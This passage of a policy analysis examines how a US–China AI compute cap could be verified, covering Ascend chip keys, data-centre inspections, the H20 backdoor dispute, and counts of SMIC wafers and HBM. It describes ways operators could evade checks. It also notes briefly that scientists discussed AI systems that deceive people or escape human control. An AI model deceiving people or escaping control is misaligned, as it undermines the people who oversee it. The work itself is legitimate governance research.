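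A large AI model involves a vast number of such sums, and each chip design arranges them in its own way. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes differences even between generations of Nvidia chips. If officials have to accept small mismatches, a cheat can hide messages or unreported software changes among them.

Cankaya tried to remove the mismatches by imitating the rounding exactly. His program runs on ordinary processors and predicts the results of four Nvidia chip models. On one part of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared, to the last bit. To repeat the work, officials need to know the chip model, the exact AI model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed at once. He estimates that this method, though slow,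 would need only tens to hundreds of processors to check a large data centre.

Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips running finished models. To do the same for the Ascend, researchers would have to measure how its arithmetic units round and how Huawei's CANN software orders the sums. Other researchers have already measured AMD's chips in this way, so Cankaya expects the method to carry over to other hardware. But *Hawkeye* (2026) calls faithful imitation of Nvidia's matrix units "non-trivial", even though researchers have studied them for years.

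The neutral data centre could use real Ascends with the same version of CANN instead of imitating them. Someone would have to supply the chips, and the Americans might suspect that the chips contained hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues suggest controlling all traffic in and out of such machines, so that neither side has to trust them. The data centre might not need many chips. By a rough calculation, 100 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilisation would take about two days to repeat a thousandth of China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter training run. But running the job on 100 chips instead of 8,192 could change the order in which numbers are added, so the software would have to preserve the original order.

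Training is harder to repeat exactly than everyday use because some of its software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Developers can avoid this, and Cankaya says the leading ones already prefer to because doing so makes their training more stable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a tool that lets outsiders use Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors to check any step of a model's pretraining. The model is tiny compared with LongCat-2.0, but it shows that checks across different makers' chips are possible when developers plan for them. An agreement could require operators of Ascend clusters to use software that allows such checks, though it might slow their training.

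### Refused access, hidden sites and late detection

All of this depends on access that China may refuse. Inspectors would have to keep their initial count up to date, because chips fail and operators replace them. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's experience with H100s. At that rate, DeepSeek's planned cluster would have about 77 failures a day. Not every failure requires a new chip, but Harack and colleagues think inspectors may have to watch whenever someone works on the hardware.

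Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to check. For these, Harack and colleagues suggest sealed data centres in shipping containers, which both sides inspect before the owner moves them to a secret location. They call the idea highly speculative. Without access to a site, governments must rely on satellites and spies, which can reveal a large building and its power supply but rarely what its chips compute.

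The parties to an agreement also have to find undeclared data centres, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls a critical challenge. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ operations could need as few as 430 H100-equivalents, so the register would have to be almost perfect to enforce such a low limit. Breaking a cap of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would require a hidden site about 100 times as large, which intelligence agencies could probably find.

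Officials might also prove a violation too late to prevent it, because large clusters are so fast. DeepSeek's planned cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in half a day, long before officials had picked their samples and repeated the work. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site before a run begins. A higher cap would give officials more time, since the same cluster would need about seven weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations.

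Once officials find a violation, their government has to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or something harsher. Traffic limits and sealed boxes can physically restrain an operator only until the operator removes them. Cameras and seals would show the removal, so the main protection is the operator's fear of being caught.

### What shared keys would add

Keys could stop a forbidden run before it starts, provided the chip can recognise the run and the owner cannot break the protection. Scher and colleagues also hope that secure chips will eventually allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted uses. Harack and colleagues see value in using on-chip and network methods together, because an operator who defeated one would still have to defeat the other.

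The two countries could use different mixes of chip keys and data-centre checks. The United States could rely on keyed chips for much of its reporting, while China opened its Ascend clusters to inspectors and network taps. Washington would then learn about Chinese-made chips too. China would have to accept more foreign inspectors than the United States did, and might ask for something in return.

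Joint signing could also apply to a sealed box around an Ascend chip, while Huawei kept signing the chip's own firmware. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that several parties approve each enforcement action by any device that can enforce rules as well as check compliance.

Keys cannot reveal an undeclared data centre or show that a declared one contains no unkeyed chips. A regime built on keyed chips would therefore still need some of the inspectors and registers used to check data centres.

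## Whether China would build a shared mechanism into its own chips

No Chinese official, company or scholar appears to have publicly proposed, accepted or rejected joint US–China keys for Chinese chips, though a handful of searches in Chinese and English could have missed an obscure paper or a private discussion. Western research on verification often does not address the question either. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, covers technical feasibility but not friction over law, commerce or sovereignty. The best clue to how Beijing would respond is its hostile reaction to American plans for tracking chips.

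### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and hand over supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors.

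The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Its supporters reject China's interpretation of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches and only requires companies to verify where their chips are. That is unlikely to satisfy the Chinese regulator, which objected to location tracking as well as remote shutdown.

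A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The larger threat was a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and operators of critical infrastructure in China then had to remove its chips from their supply chains.

Chinese experts soon explained in the press how such a backdoor might work. *警惕！芯片安装“后门”，招数不少* (马 and 武, 2025), an article in the state-run Global Times, collected several explanations, two of which closely resemble parts of a shared key regime. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, described a small processor that a chipmaker had added to control and monitor the main one. He warned that a flaw or deliberate backdoor in the small processor's software would open the whole machine to an attacker. A flexHEG's guarantee processor is also a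 small processor that monitors a larger one. An operating licence works much like the start-up code that analysts at Qi An Xin, another Chinese security company, described. That code checks a chip's location or authorisation, and stops the chip from starting or slows it down if the check fails.

The article also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which the US National Security Agency wanted in secure telephones so that the government could listen in using keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia used the same example in its own defence. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the company's chips should never have kill switches. Nvidia, the leading American supplier, and the Chinese press agreed that such mechanisms are dangerous, although Nvidia denied having built any.

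Joint keys would remove one of these fears, since Washington could not change the firmware without China's signature, but they would not remove the fear of hidden functions. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Chinese press that outsiders could not quickly check the H20 because most of its design is secret and its firmware is closed. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. It is hard to say what evidence would have been enough. Washington would face the same difficulty if Huawei announced that its Ascends now required two keys.

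In *H20 Hate From Official China*, Schneider and Zhang think several parts of the Chinese government had different reasons for joining in the alarm. The security agencies distrust foreign technology. Industrial planners wanted customers for Huawei and perhaps lower prices from Nvidia. Diplomats did not want to owe Washington a favour for allowing H20 sales, and could hold out for something more valuable, such as HBM or chipmaking tools.

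China also had real grounds for suspicion. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers. The Chinese authorities' advice to avoid the H20 was strongest for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). If their only aim had been to help Huawei, the authorities would have had less reason to single out those users. A better offer might overcome the commercial motives, but only a mechanism that Chinese engineers can take apart would do much to ease the security concerns.

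### Sovereignty and safety in Chinese statements

Chinese scholars have criticised American monitoring of data centres even where China is not the target. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft rule that the US Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. The rule would probably have required foreign buyers of more than 1,000 top Nvidia chips to disclose what their data centres were for and who rented them, and American officials might have inspected the sites. The article argues that such checks challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and turn its data centres into something like American enclaves.

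Much of its criticism, however, is that the rule was one-sided, because the United States would have learned other countries' secrets without revealing its own. A regime that gave Chinese officials the same rights over American data centres would avoid that complaint, but the objection to foreign officials reading the logs of a data centre on Chinese soil would remain.

Huawei's position is harder to reconcile with a shared mechanism. Eric Xu said in September 2026 that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide whether they can obtain certain products, ServerNews reported. He conceded that Chinese AI chips are less powerful than imported ones but said their supply is guaranteed. For that reason, he said, China must become fully independent in making them. He was talking about supply, not firmware, but an Ascend chip that needed an American signature would give outsiders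 the kind of decision he objected to.

China's official position on AI governance could support either accepting or rejecting a shared mechanism. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to stay under human control, and a mutual agreement could serve that aim. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, and an American veto over Chinese chips would fit badly with that position.

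The most encouraging signs come from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western researchers together to discuss extreme risks from AI. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to support research into verifying safety claims independently. At a later meeting in Shanghai, participants discussed AI systems that deceive people or escape human control, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The participants included the computer scientist Andrew Yao; Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They are influential, but supporting research into verification is a much smaller commitment than accepting American keys in Huawei's chips.

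### Reasons to refuse

Beijing's most obvious reason to refuse is that it supports Chinese chips largely to escape foreign control. If chips needed a licence signed by both governments, Washington could switch off Ascend chips, which it cannot do today. Even if only changes to the rules needed both signatures, China would have to ask Washington before relaxing a limit on its own computers. Some Western research gives Beijing further reason for suspicion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments might want licences on AI chips when they deal with "less trusted actors", and American officials would surely count China among them.

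Chinese manufacturers have also worked hard to get rid of American parts. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time on this for two years, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. If every Huawei Ascend chip had to contain an American component, Washington could halt production by withholding it. A large stockpile would protect Huawei for a while, and China might insist on one.

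Signed reports could also reveal military work. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, an analyst who used to work on AI weapons at the US Defense Department, says billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China and that some went to military AI research organisations. He adds that both governments consider this technology fundamental to future military superiority. A report that a chip was running a large job at a certain place would be useful intelligence even if it revealed nothing about the model.

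The two governments could exempt military sites, and both would probably want to. But about a thousand Ascend chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations, so even a small exemption might make the cap ineffective.

Sharing the design with Americans and letting them examine finished chips might also expose manufacturing secrets. Measurements of the dies would show how far SMIC's process had advanced, and markings on the memory might identify foreign suppliers that had broken export rules. The United States could use this information as evidence for further sanctions.

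The extra demand on China's scarce factory capacity is a weaker objection, at least for silicon. Suppose each Ascend needs one extra Chinese-made security processor of 100 square millimetres, a generous size chosen for illustration. At the defect rate used earlier for Ascend dies, one wafer would yield about 490 good processors. Supplying processors for Huawei's 1.5 million chips a year would take about 250 wafers a month, less than half a percent of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC in 2026. The processors need no HBM, the part Huawei lacks most.

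Huawei is shorter of time than of wafers. Redesigning the Ascend for joint keys would take engineers away from improving its speed and software, and any delay would hurt while Huawei cannot fill its orders. New American limits on rented computing power would make a delay more harmful. Those limits may force Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, to postpone its next model to early 2027 or later, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

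### Reasons to agree

Keying American chips alone would give China a check on American computing power, so China has no need to key its own chips if Washington will accept that deal. Washington probably won't, and China would then have to key its Ascend chips to get any limit on American AI.

An equal cap on training runs could benefit China a lot, because it would hold back American developers more, as they have far more computing power. A cap of 10²⁷ operations, for instance, would forbid runs that American developers could carry out fairly easily and many times over. Each such run would need about half of Huawei's 2026 output for 90 days, even at 30% utilisation.

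Memory and chipmaking tools are the most tangible incentives the United States could offer. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output so much that even a modest supply would make up for the cost of adding security processors. American officials would have to accept that the memory would make Huawei stronger and that China might keep the chips after leaving the agreement. They could release the memory in small batches, each matched to a batch of keyed Ascend chips.

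Fear of losing control of AI is the reason that would matter most to the regime's supporters and the hardest to measure. The scientists at the Shanghai meeting share this fear, and official documents mention human control, but neither shows that Chinese leaders fear dangerous AI more than they fear American influence over their chips.

### What the chips would need

Each of Huawei's Ascend chips would need start-up code that checks two signatures, a unique secret key for signing reports, and enough physical protection to stop its owner from extracting the key. The code that makes the first check at start-up is in memory that nobody can rewrite, so Huawei could not securely add the two-signature check to chips already in use and would have to build the mechanism into a new generation.

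Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for a redesign. If work began at the start of 2027, the first keyed Ascend would appear between 2028 and 2031, which would be in time for the Ascend 970 only if everything went well. An existing Ascend sealed in a box with a separate security processor might be ready sooner.

Chinese chips have some of the foundations for a shared mechanism. Hygon's server processors descend from designs that the American company AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture, and they can encrypt a customer's data so that the data centre's operator cannot read it. But these are general-purpose processors, and their protection does not automatically extend to an AI accelerator in the same machine. In 2024 researchers at Huawei described Ascend-CC, a confidential-computing design that encrypts models and data on Ascend chips and attests to the work the chips run. Like Nvidia's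 security features, it is meant to protect customers, not to withstand attack by a government with its own chip laboratory.

China also has its own cryptographic standards, including SM2 for digital signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. The American side would normally use different algorithms, but this causes little difficulty if each government has a separate key. The chip can hash the firmware twice, checking the Chinese signature with SM2 and SM3 and the American one with American algorithms. This requires some extra code, but neither government has to rely on the other's algorithms.

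Requiring two signatures, one made with each country's own algorithm, could matter to both sides. If one algorithm had a secret weakness, a forger would still have to break the other. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The two governments would lose this protection against a weak algorithm if they split one key into shares, because both shares would belong to the same algorithm.

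Aarne and Petrie see three ways for rival states to create a mechanism they might trust: reviewing an existing design, developing a new one together, or each contributing parts that check the other's. Existing commercial designs would save time, but they are usually too opaque and too weak to satisfy a rival state. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid the secrecy because Chinese and American engineers can both read them, but they might still contain a subtle weakness. A very suspicious government might insist on a new design in which each side justifies every choice to the other.

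### One checker from each country

The third option needs the least trust, so it suits the United States and China best. In this version of the flexHEG, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, which could be an Ascend, passes through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc.

1. Both governments agree on a public specification for the guarantee processor. A Chinese company designs and makes one version, and an American company the other.
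2. Huawei mounts the two processors beside the Ascend, in the path between the chip and the outside world.
3. When the operator starts a job, both processors receive the same information and apply the same rule to it.
4. A small circuit compares their answers. If both allow the job, the data passes through.
5. If the answers differ, the device locks down.

If the Chinese processor contained a hidden command that made it approve forbidden training runs, the American one would still refuse them, the answers would not match, and the command would achieve nothing. Huawei could keep signing the Ascend's firmware and keep its design secret, because the chip can communicate only through the two processors. Washington would no longer have to rely on Huawei's certificate, since the American processor would sign its own report. Aarne and Petrie add that other countries could trust the device too, as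 long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

The design protects less well against shutdowns. A hidden command in the American processor could not let forbidden work through, but it could make the processor give a wrong answer, which would lock the Ascend. Chinese media saw the same danger in the H20. Huawei could block outside messages from reaching the American processor directly, but a date or a pattern in ordinary data might still trigger the command. The parties could instead agree that a mismatch leads to a report and an inspection, without locking the chip. Beijing would probably prefer that, although forbidden work could then continue until the inspectors arrived.

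Accidental faults would also be a nuisance. If each of the two guarantee processors failed in 1% of devices a year, again an illustrative figure, a system of 8,192 Ascends would have about three lockdowns a week. The processors would also have to keep up with the fast links between chips. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of joining the two processors to others.

The circuit that compares the answers also has to be protected, because an owner who could reach it might wire it to report a match every time. Both countries therefore have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one enclosure inside another, with each bloc supplying one. China might know how to open its own enclosure without leaving a trace, but it would still have to get through the American one.

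A cheaper alternative is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips. American enclosures would surround Ascends in China and Chinese ones would surround Nvidia chips in the United States, so each maker would have a strong reason to build them well. This would not work for the guarantee processors. If an American company made the only guarantee processor in an Ascend, a deliberate flaw in its licence mechanism could restrict the chip in ways China did not expect.

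Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication could raise the overhead from 5% to 10% without ruining the proposal. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has built the device to measure its cost. At the rough average of $8,000 for an Ascend, 10% would be $800 a chip, or $1.2 billion a year for 1.5 million chips. China's government spends far more than that on its chip industry, so it could afford the cost.

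### American sanctions

Even if Beijing agreed, American law would be an obstacle. In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. In 2020, it cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips produced with American technology, and that December it added SMIC to the list. CSIS reports that since 2020 American companies have not been allowed to renew Huawei's licences for chip-design software or supply updates. Wider controls introduced in October 2022 restricted even expert advice to China's advanced chipmakers.

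Under controls like these, an American company would need an export licence to sell guarantee processors to Huawei, and American engineers who helped SMIC fit them could break the law. Publishing the design would avoid part of the problem, because American export rules generally do not cover published technology. In 2020 the Commerce Department also made an exception that lets American companies share some technology with Huawei in standards bodies. The two sides could probably agree on a public specification this way.

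The enclosure would be harder. Aarne and Petrie think experts can check finished software and the logical design of a finished processor, but mathematical proofs help much less with physical defences, so they recommend close collaboration on the enclosure. American and Chinese engineers would have to attack each other's prototypes and explain why the attacks worked, which is the kind of practical help that sanctions aim to prevent.

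Washington could remove these obstacles by granting licences for one narrow project. Officials would have to defend the decision to Congress, which NPR reports was considering even stricter limits on chip exports in December 2026. They might argue that the project concerned security parts and would not make Ascends any faster. A deal that also included HBM would be much harder to defend.

### Terms that China might accept

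China is least likely to accept an American-designed mechanism with operating licences that Washington could refuse to renew. The H20 dispute shows how Beijing would describe such a mechanism. Huawei would also lose its main selling point. A demand to cover every Ascend, including those in military hands, would probably fail on the American side for the same reason, because the Pentagon would not want Chinese processors in its own data centres.

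A modest exchange at civilian sites has a better chance. Each country could fit a few large data centres with devices that only report on training runs and contain one guarantee processor from each side. A mismatch would lead to an inspection, but would not lock the chips. Both governments would publish the design beforehand, and the arrangement would lapse after a year or two unless both renewed it. China would lose little if it went badly, and its engineers would learn how an American guarantee processor behaves.

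Beijing would still want something in return. Reports from equally large American sites might be enough if Chinese leaders were worried about where American AI was heading. Otherwise the United States would probably have to offer memory or chipmaking tools as well, and the amount would depend on how soon CXMT could supply Huawei with memory. Network taps and inspectors could provide much of the same information without any change to Huawei's Ascend chips, so China might well offer those first.

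## Whether outsiders could confirm what SMIC produces

If China promised to key its Ascend chips, American officials would want to know whether the declared chips contained the mechanism, and whether SMIC, which makes the Ascend logic dies, was secretly making unkeyed ones. Testing a sample of finished chips could settle most doubts about the declared ones. But the sample would miss any chips that left the factory unrecorded, so inspectors looking for secret production would have to account for everything that enters and leaves the factory.

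### Testing the declared chips

Aarne and Petrie describe how officials from an international body, the main signatories, or both could oversee the production of flexHEG devices. For an Ascend fitted with guarantee processors, the checks would run roughly as follows.

1. The factory that makes the guarantee processors locks its machines to the agreed design, and an international official must authorise any change.
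2. Cameras run continuously, and an observer from each bloc is always on site. Staff go through background checks for links to intelligence agencies.
3. Each finished processor goes to a randomly chosen testing site, which the manufacturer does not run.
4. Parts travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
5. Inspectors pick a small random sample of finished devices, such as one in 1,000. They feed them unexpected inputs, attack them to see whether they disable themselves, and image the circuits of some in detail to compare them with the design.
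6. Buyers receive randomly assigned devices, so a cheat who got an altered batch past the inspectors could not simply buy that batch.

Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure and rewarding intelligence agencies that defeat it in authorised tests. They think even an imperfect version would probably make the factory a harder target than the finished devices.

Randomly assigning chips to buyers would be less effective in China than in a worldwide market, because nearly all Ascends stay in the country. If the Chinese government were behind an altered batch, it could collect the chips from several Chinese companies afterwards. Verification would therefore depend more on the sample.

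The calculation resembles the one for data-centre records, but here *p* is the share of devices tested and *n* the number altered. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 altered devices and a sample of one in 1,000, this is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Aarne and Petrie give the same 63%, though their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance of sampling none, which is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The table shows how the result changes with batch size and testing rate.

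| Altered chips | One in 1,000 tested | One in 300 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

About 860 Ascend 950s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation, so a cap that low would call for the heavier testing. Imaging and attacking a chip usually ruins it, so testing one in 300 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips a year would use up 5,000 of them. At a rough average of $8,000 each, they would be worth about $40 million, which is a tolerable price for an agreement of this importance.

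The formula assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they test one. Some alterations might show up only in detailed images, and Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only part of the sample to save money. If inspectors image a tenth of the sample, the effective sampling rate falls to one chip in 10,000, and the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to about 10%. The images are also hard to use because checking a scanned chip layout against the code that describes its design is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

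It would be much easier to catch Huawei if it burned only its own public key into an Ascend. A tester could try loading firmware signed only by Huawei, which the chip would run but a chip keyed for the shared regime would reject. This test doesn't damage the chip, so testers could run it on every declared chip and reserve imaging for finding hidden functions.

### Counting wafers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspections of chip factories could establish how many chips they make and what kind, and reveal any chips that lack an agreed mechanism. It also raises the possibility of continuous monitoring. A factory on SMIC's scale would need it, because very few wafers are enough to supply a large secret cluster.

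As an illustration that does not use SMIC's own data, suppose the company wanted to make 100,000 unkeyed chips like the Ascend 950, each with two dies of 400 square millimetres. A wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Suppose also that half of them work.

100,000 × 2 ÷ (143 × 0.5) ≈ 2,800 wafers

That is under 5% of one month's production at SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, which SemiAnalysis estimates at 60,000 wafer starts a month. The result depends on the yield.

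| Share of dies that work | Wafers needed | Share of one month's starts | Share of one year's starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,000 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 35% | 4,000 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2,800 | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 2,000 | 3.3% | 0.3% |

At 30% utilisation, these 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks. To be confident that nobody had made them in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of SMIC's advanced wafers. The task gets harder as SMIC improves, because each diverted wafer yields more chips. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, a cheat would need only about 24 wafers at 50% yield.

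SMIC could also report every wafer honestly but understate how many dies work. If half of them worked and SMIC reported 45%, then by the time it had delivered the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026, it would have made about 119,000 more that its records listed as scrap. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejected dies, test some of them and watch the factory destroy them.

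The long production time also makes SMIC's output harder to confirm. If SMIC takes eight months to turn a wafer into packaged chips, about 700,000 Ascend 950s are in progress at any moment. The wafers started in a month won't match the chips finished that month, so inspectors would need to follow each batch through the factory.

SMIC could also hide wafers by recording them as phone-chip production. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors as well as its Ascends, and that phone chips take up more of the capacity because small dies are more profitable while yields are poor. If SMIC recorded the 2,800 wafers as Kirin production, Huawei would have to explain why about 900,000 phone chips were missing, according to a rough calculation that assumes 137-square-millimetre dies and a 70% yield. Inspectors could roughly check the records against phone sales, but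 Huawei could say that the chips were in storage.

An inspector inside the factory could tell phone chips from Ascends much more easily, since a wafer of phone chips has more than three times as many dies. The overlap is mainly a problem for an agreement that relies on paperwork. Even a sudden change in the product mix might have an innocent explanation, because Patel and colleagues expect Huawei to make fewer phone chips if it needs the capacity for AI.

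### Memory, packaging and machines

Other companies' records can help confirm SMIC's output, because a finished AI chip needs more than logic dies. An Ascend 910C has two logic dies and about eight stacks of HBM in one package. A secret batch of 100,000 chips would therefore leave 200,000 dies unaccounted for at SMIC, about 800,000 stacks at the memory suppliers and 100,000 packages at the packaging firms. All of these companies would have to falsify their records by matching amounts to hide the batch.

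Memory is the best of these checks while it remains scarce. The secret batch would need 40% of the 2 million HBM stacks that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT in 2026, but less than 1% of SMIC's advanced wafers for a year. However, they think China could make tens of millions of stacks a year once it equips its factories for HBM, and at 20 million stacks the batch would need only 4% of output.

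Imported memory makes the count less reliable. Inspectors would need to know how many of the 13 million stacks that Chinese buyers acquired abroad remained, and how many more smugglers had brought in. Patel and colleagues found that distributors had supplied HBM to China attached to chips that did not work. An inspector who checked only shipments labelled as memory would probably have missed it.

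HBM records would not cover the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory. The maker of that memory could claim that a missing batch was phone memory, just as SMIC could pass off the logic dies as phone chips. Counting HBM therefore works better for detecting chips for training than chips for running finished models.

Packaging firms could provide another count. They are separate companies from SMIC and CXMT, which makes it harder to coordinate false records. But Patel and colleagues say Huawei wants to own the manufacture of its logic dies, memory and packaging, and if it did, the three sets of records would no longer be independent.

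The number of wafers a factory could process can be estimated from its chipmaking machines, but the number it actually processed cannot. Aarne and Petrie propose registering certain machines and visiting factories at random to confirm that each machine is still on its registered production line. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical system that starts earlier in the supply chain, with reports from the companies that make the machines and checks on who buys them.

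Foreign suppliers' sales records would be a good place to start checking China's chip production, because its advanced factories still depend heavily on imported machines. But the records would not cover machines from SiCarrier, the toolmaker Huawei set up to copy foreign ones, and they might not show where imported machines ended up. Patel and colleagues think more than $30 billion of imported equipment may have been diverted to Huawei's network. A factory unknown to investigators might contain both copied and diverted machines.

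### What the draft agreement would require

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would require monitoring of new AI chips from the first stage of production until they reached a declared data centre. The monitoring would cover the making of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. Several other rules in the draft would affect SMIC, CXMT and Huawei.

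- A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output, and could resume only when the agreement's technical body was satisfied.
- Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally go ahead, with tracking. Sales of the machines that make them would need the consent of both the United States and China.
- Sales of AI chips or those machines to countries outside the agreement would normally be forbidden.
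- The United States and China could jointly limit how many AI chips the members made each year, so that nobody could build up a large surplus and then leave.
- Officials would supervise the closure or conversion of any monitored factory before monitoring ended.

The halt gives Beijing a reason to admit inspectors, because refusing them would mean losing the factory's AI chips. However, officials would still have to confirm that the factory had stopped. Scher and colleagues say that a ban on all new AI chips would also require some monitoring of factories.

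Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Their main precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could stand at the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray it. A missile is hard to get past such a checkpoint, but the wafers for 100,000 AI chips would fit in one lorry among many carrying legal goods. Scher and colleagues concede that an inspector cannot easily tell what a chip does from the outside.

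*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* therefore suggests putting monitoring equipment inside chip factories too. Instruments on the production line could count wafers as they moved between machines, and inspectors could compare the building with its declared design and look for undeclared machines. Inspectors could also examine the machines to learn what they were set up to make, but this would be technically harder, would interrupt production and would risk exposing trade secrets.

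Such intrusive measures are not standard even in proposals for strict AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of these proposals and finds that six would track chip production but only three include inspections of chip factories. Scher and colleagues judge in the paper that tracking would work today because so few companies make the essential parts. They base this on TSMC, three foreign memory makers and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei's supply chain is largely separate from these companies, and the paper mentions it only as a caveat.

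### What each side would have to open to the other

Beijing would have to give inspectors the number of Ascend chips made, the wafer starts and yield for each product, the origin of the HBM, and a list of every advanced factory, including the plants that Patel and colleagues believe Huawei runs under other companies' names. They also believe Huawei obtains network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. Complete supply records would expose these arrangements, so China might first ask Washington not to punish past breaches of US export controls.

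SMIC could keep most of its manufacturing data private by giving inspectors hashes of its production records, as the proposed network recorders would do with data-centre traffic, and then opening only the records that inspectors picked at random. Inspectors would still need overall totals to compare with the memory and packaging counts.

China could fairly demand the same access to the factories behind American chips, most of which are outside the United States. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. A US–China deal would therefore need the cooperation of at least Taiwan and South Korea.

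Taiwan is the hardest case, because Beijing claims the island and the Taiwanese government would have strong reasons to keep Chinese officials out of TSMC, the island's most valuable company. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its reactors under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Using international inspectors at TSMC might also ease fears that Chinese inspectors would pass its manufacturing methods to SMIC. But China would have to trust the international inspectors, and it could insist that inspections of SMIC be no more intrusive than those of TSMC.

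Chinese officials would also need a more accurate count than American officials would. About 15,000 Nvidia B300s have the same computing power as 100,000 Ascend 950s. Those B300s are only 0.25% of the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, while the Ascends are nearly 7% of Huawei's expected output. However, China would have fewer places to watch, because American designers rely on so few suppliers.

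### What intelligence services could detect without access

If Beijing kept inspectors out, Washington would have to rely on purchased products, satellites, company records and spies. Outsiders have already learned a lot this way. CSIS describes how anyone who bought a Huawei phone and opened it could see the state of SMIC's technology from the 7-nanometre chip inside. Taking apart an Ascend could similarly show where its memory came from and whether it contained a guarantee processor, but not how many chips SMIC had made.

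Estimates of quantity are much worse. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and dismissed a reported figure about 600,000 lower, at 200,000. IDC later counted more than 300,000 in the first half of that year, which supports the higher estimate. Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025 differ by 25,000 wafers a month, enough for nearly 900,000 Ascend 950s at 50% yield. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than market analysts, but outsiders can't judge how much more.

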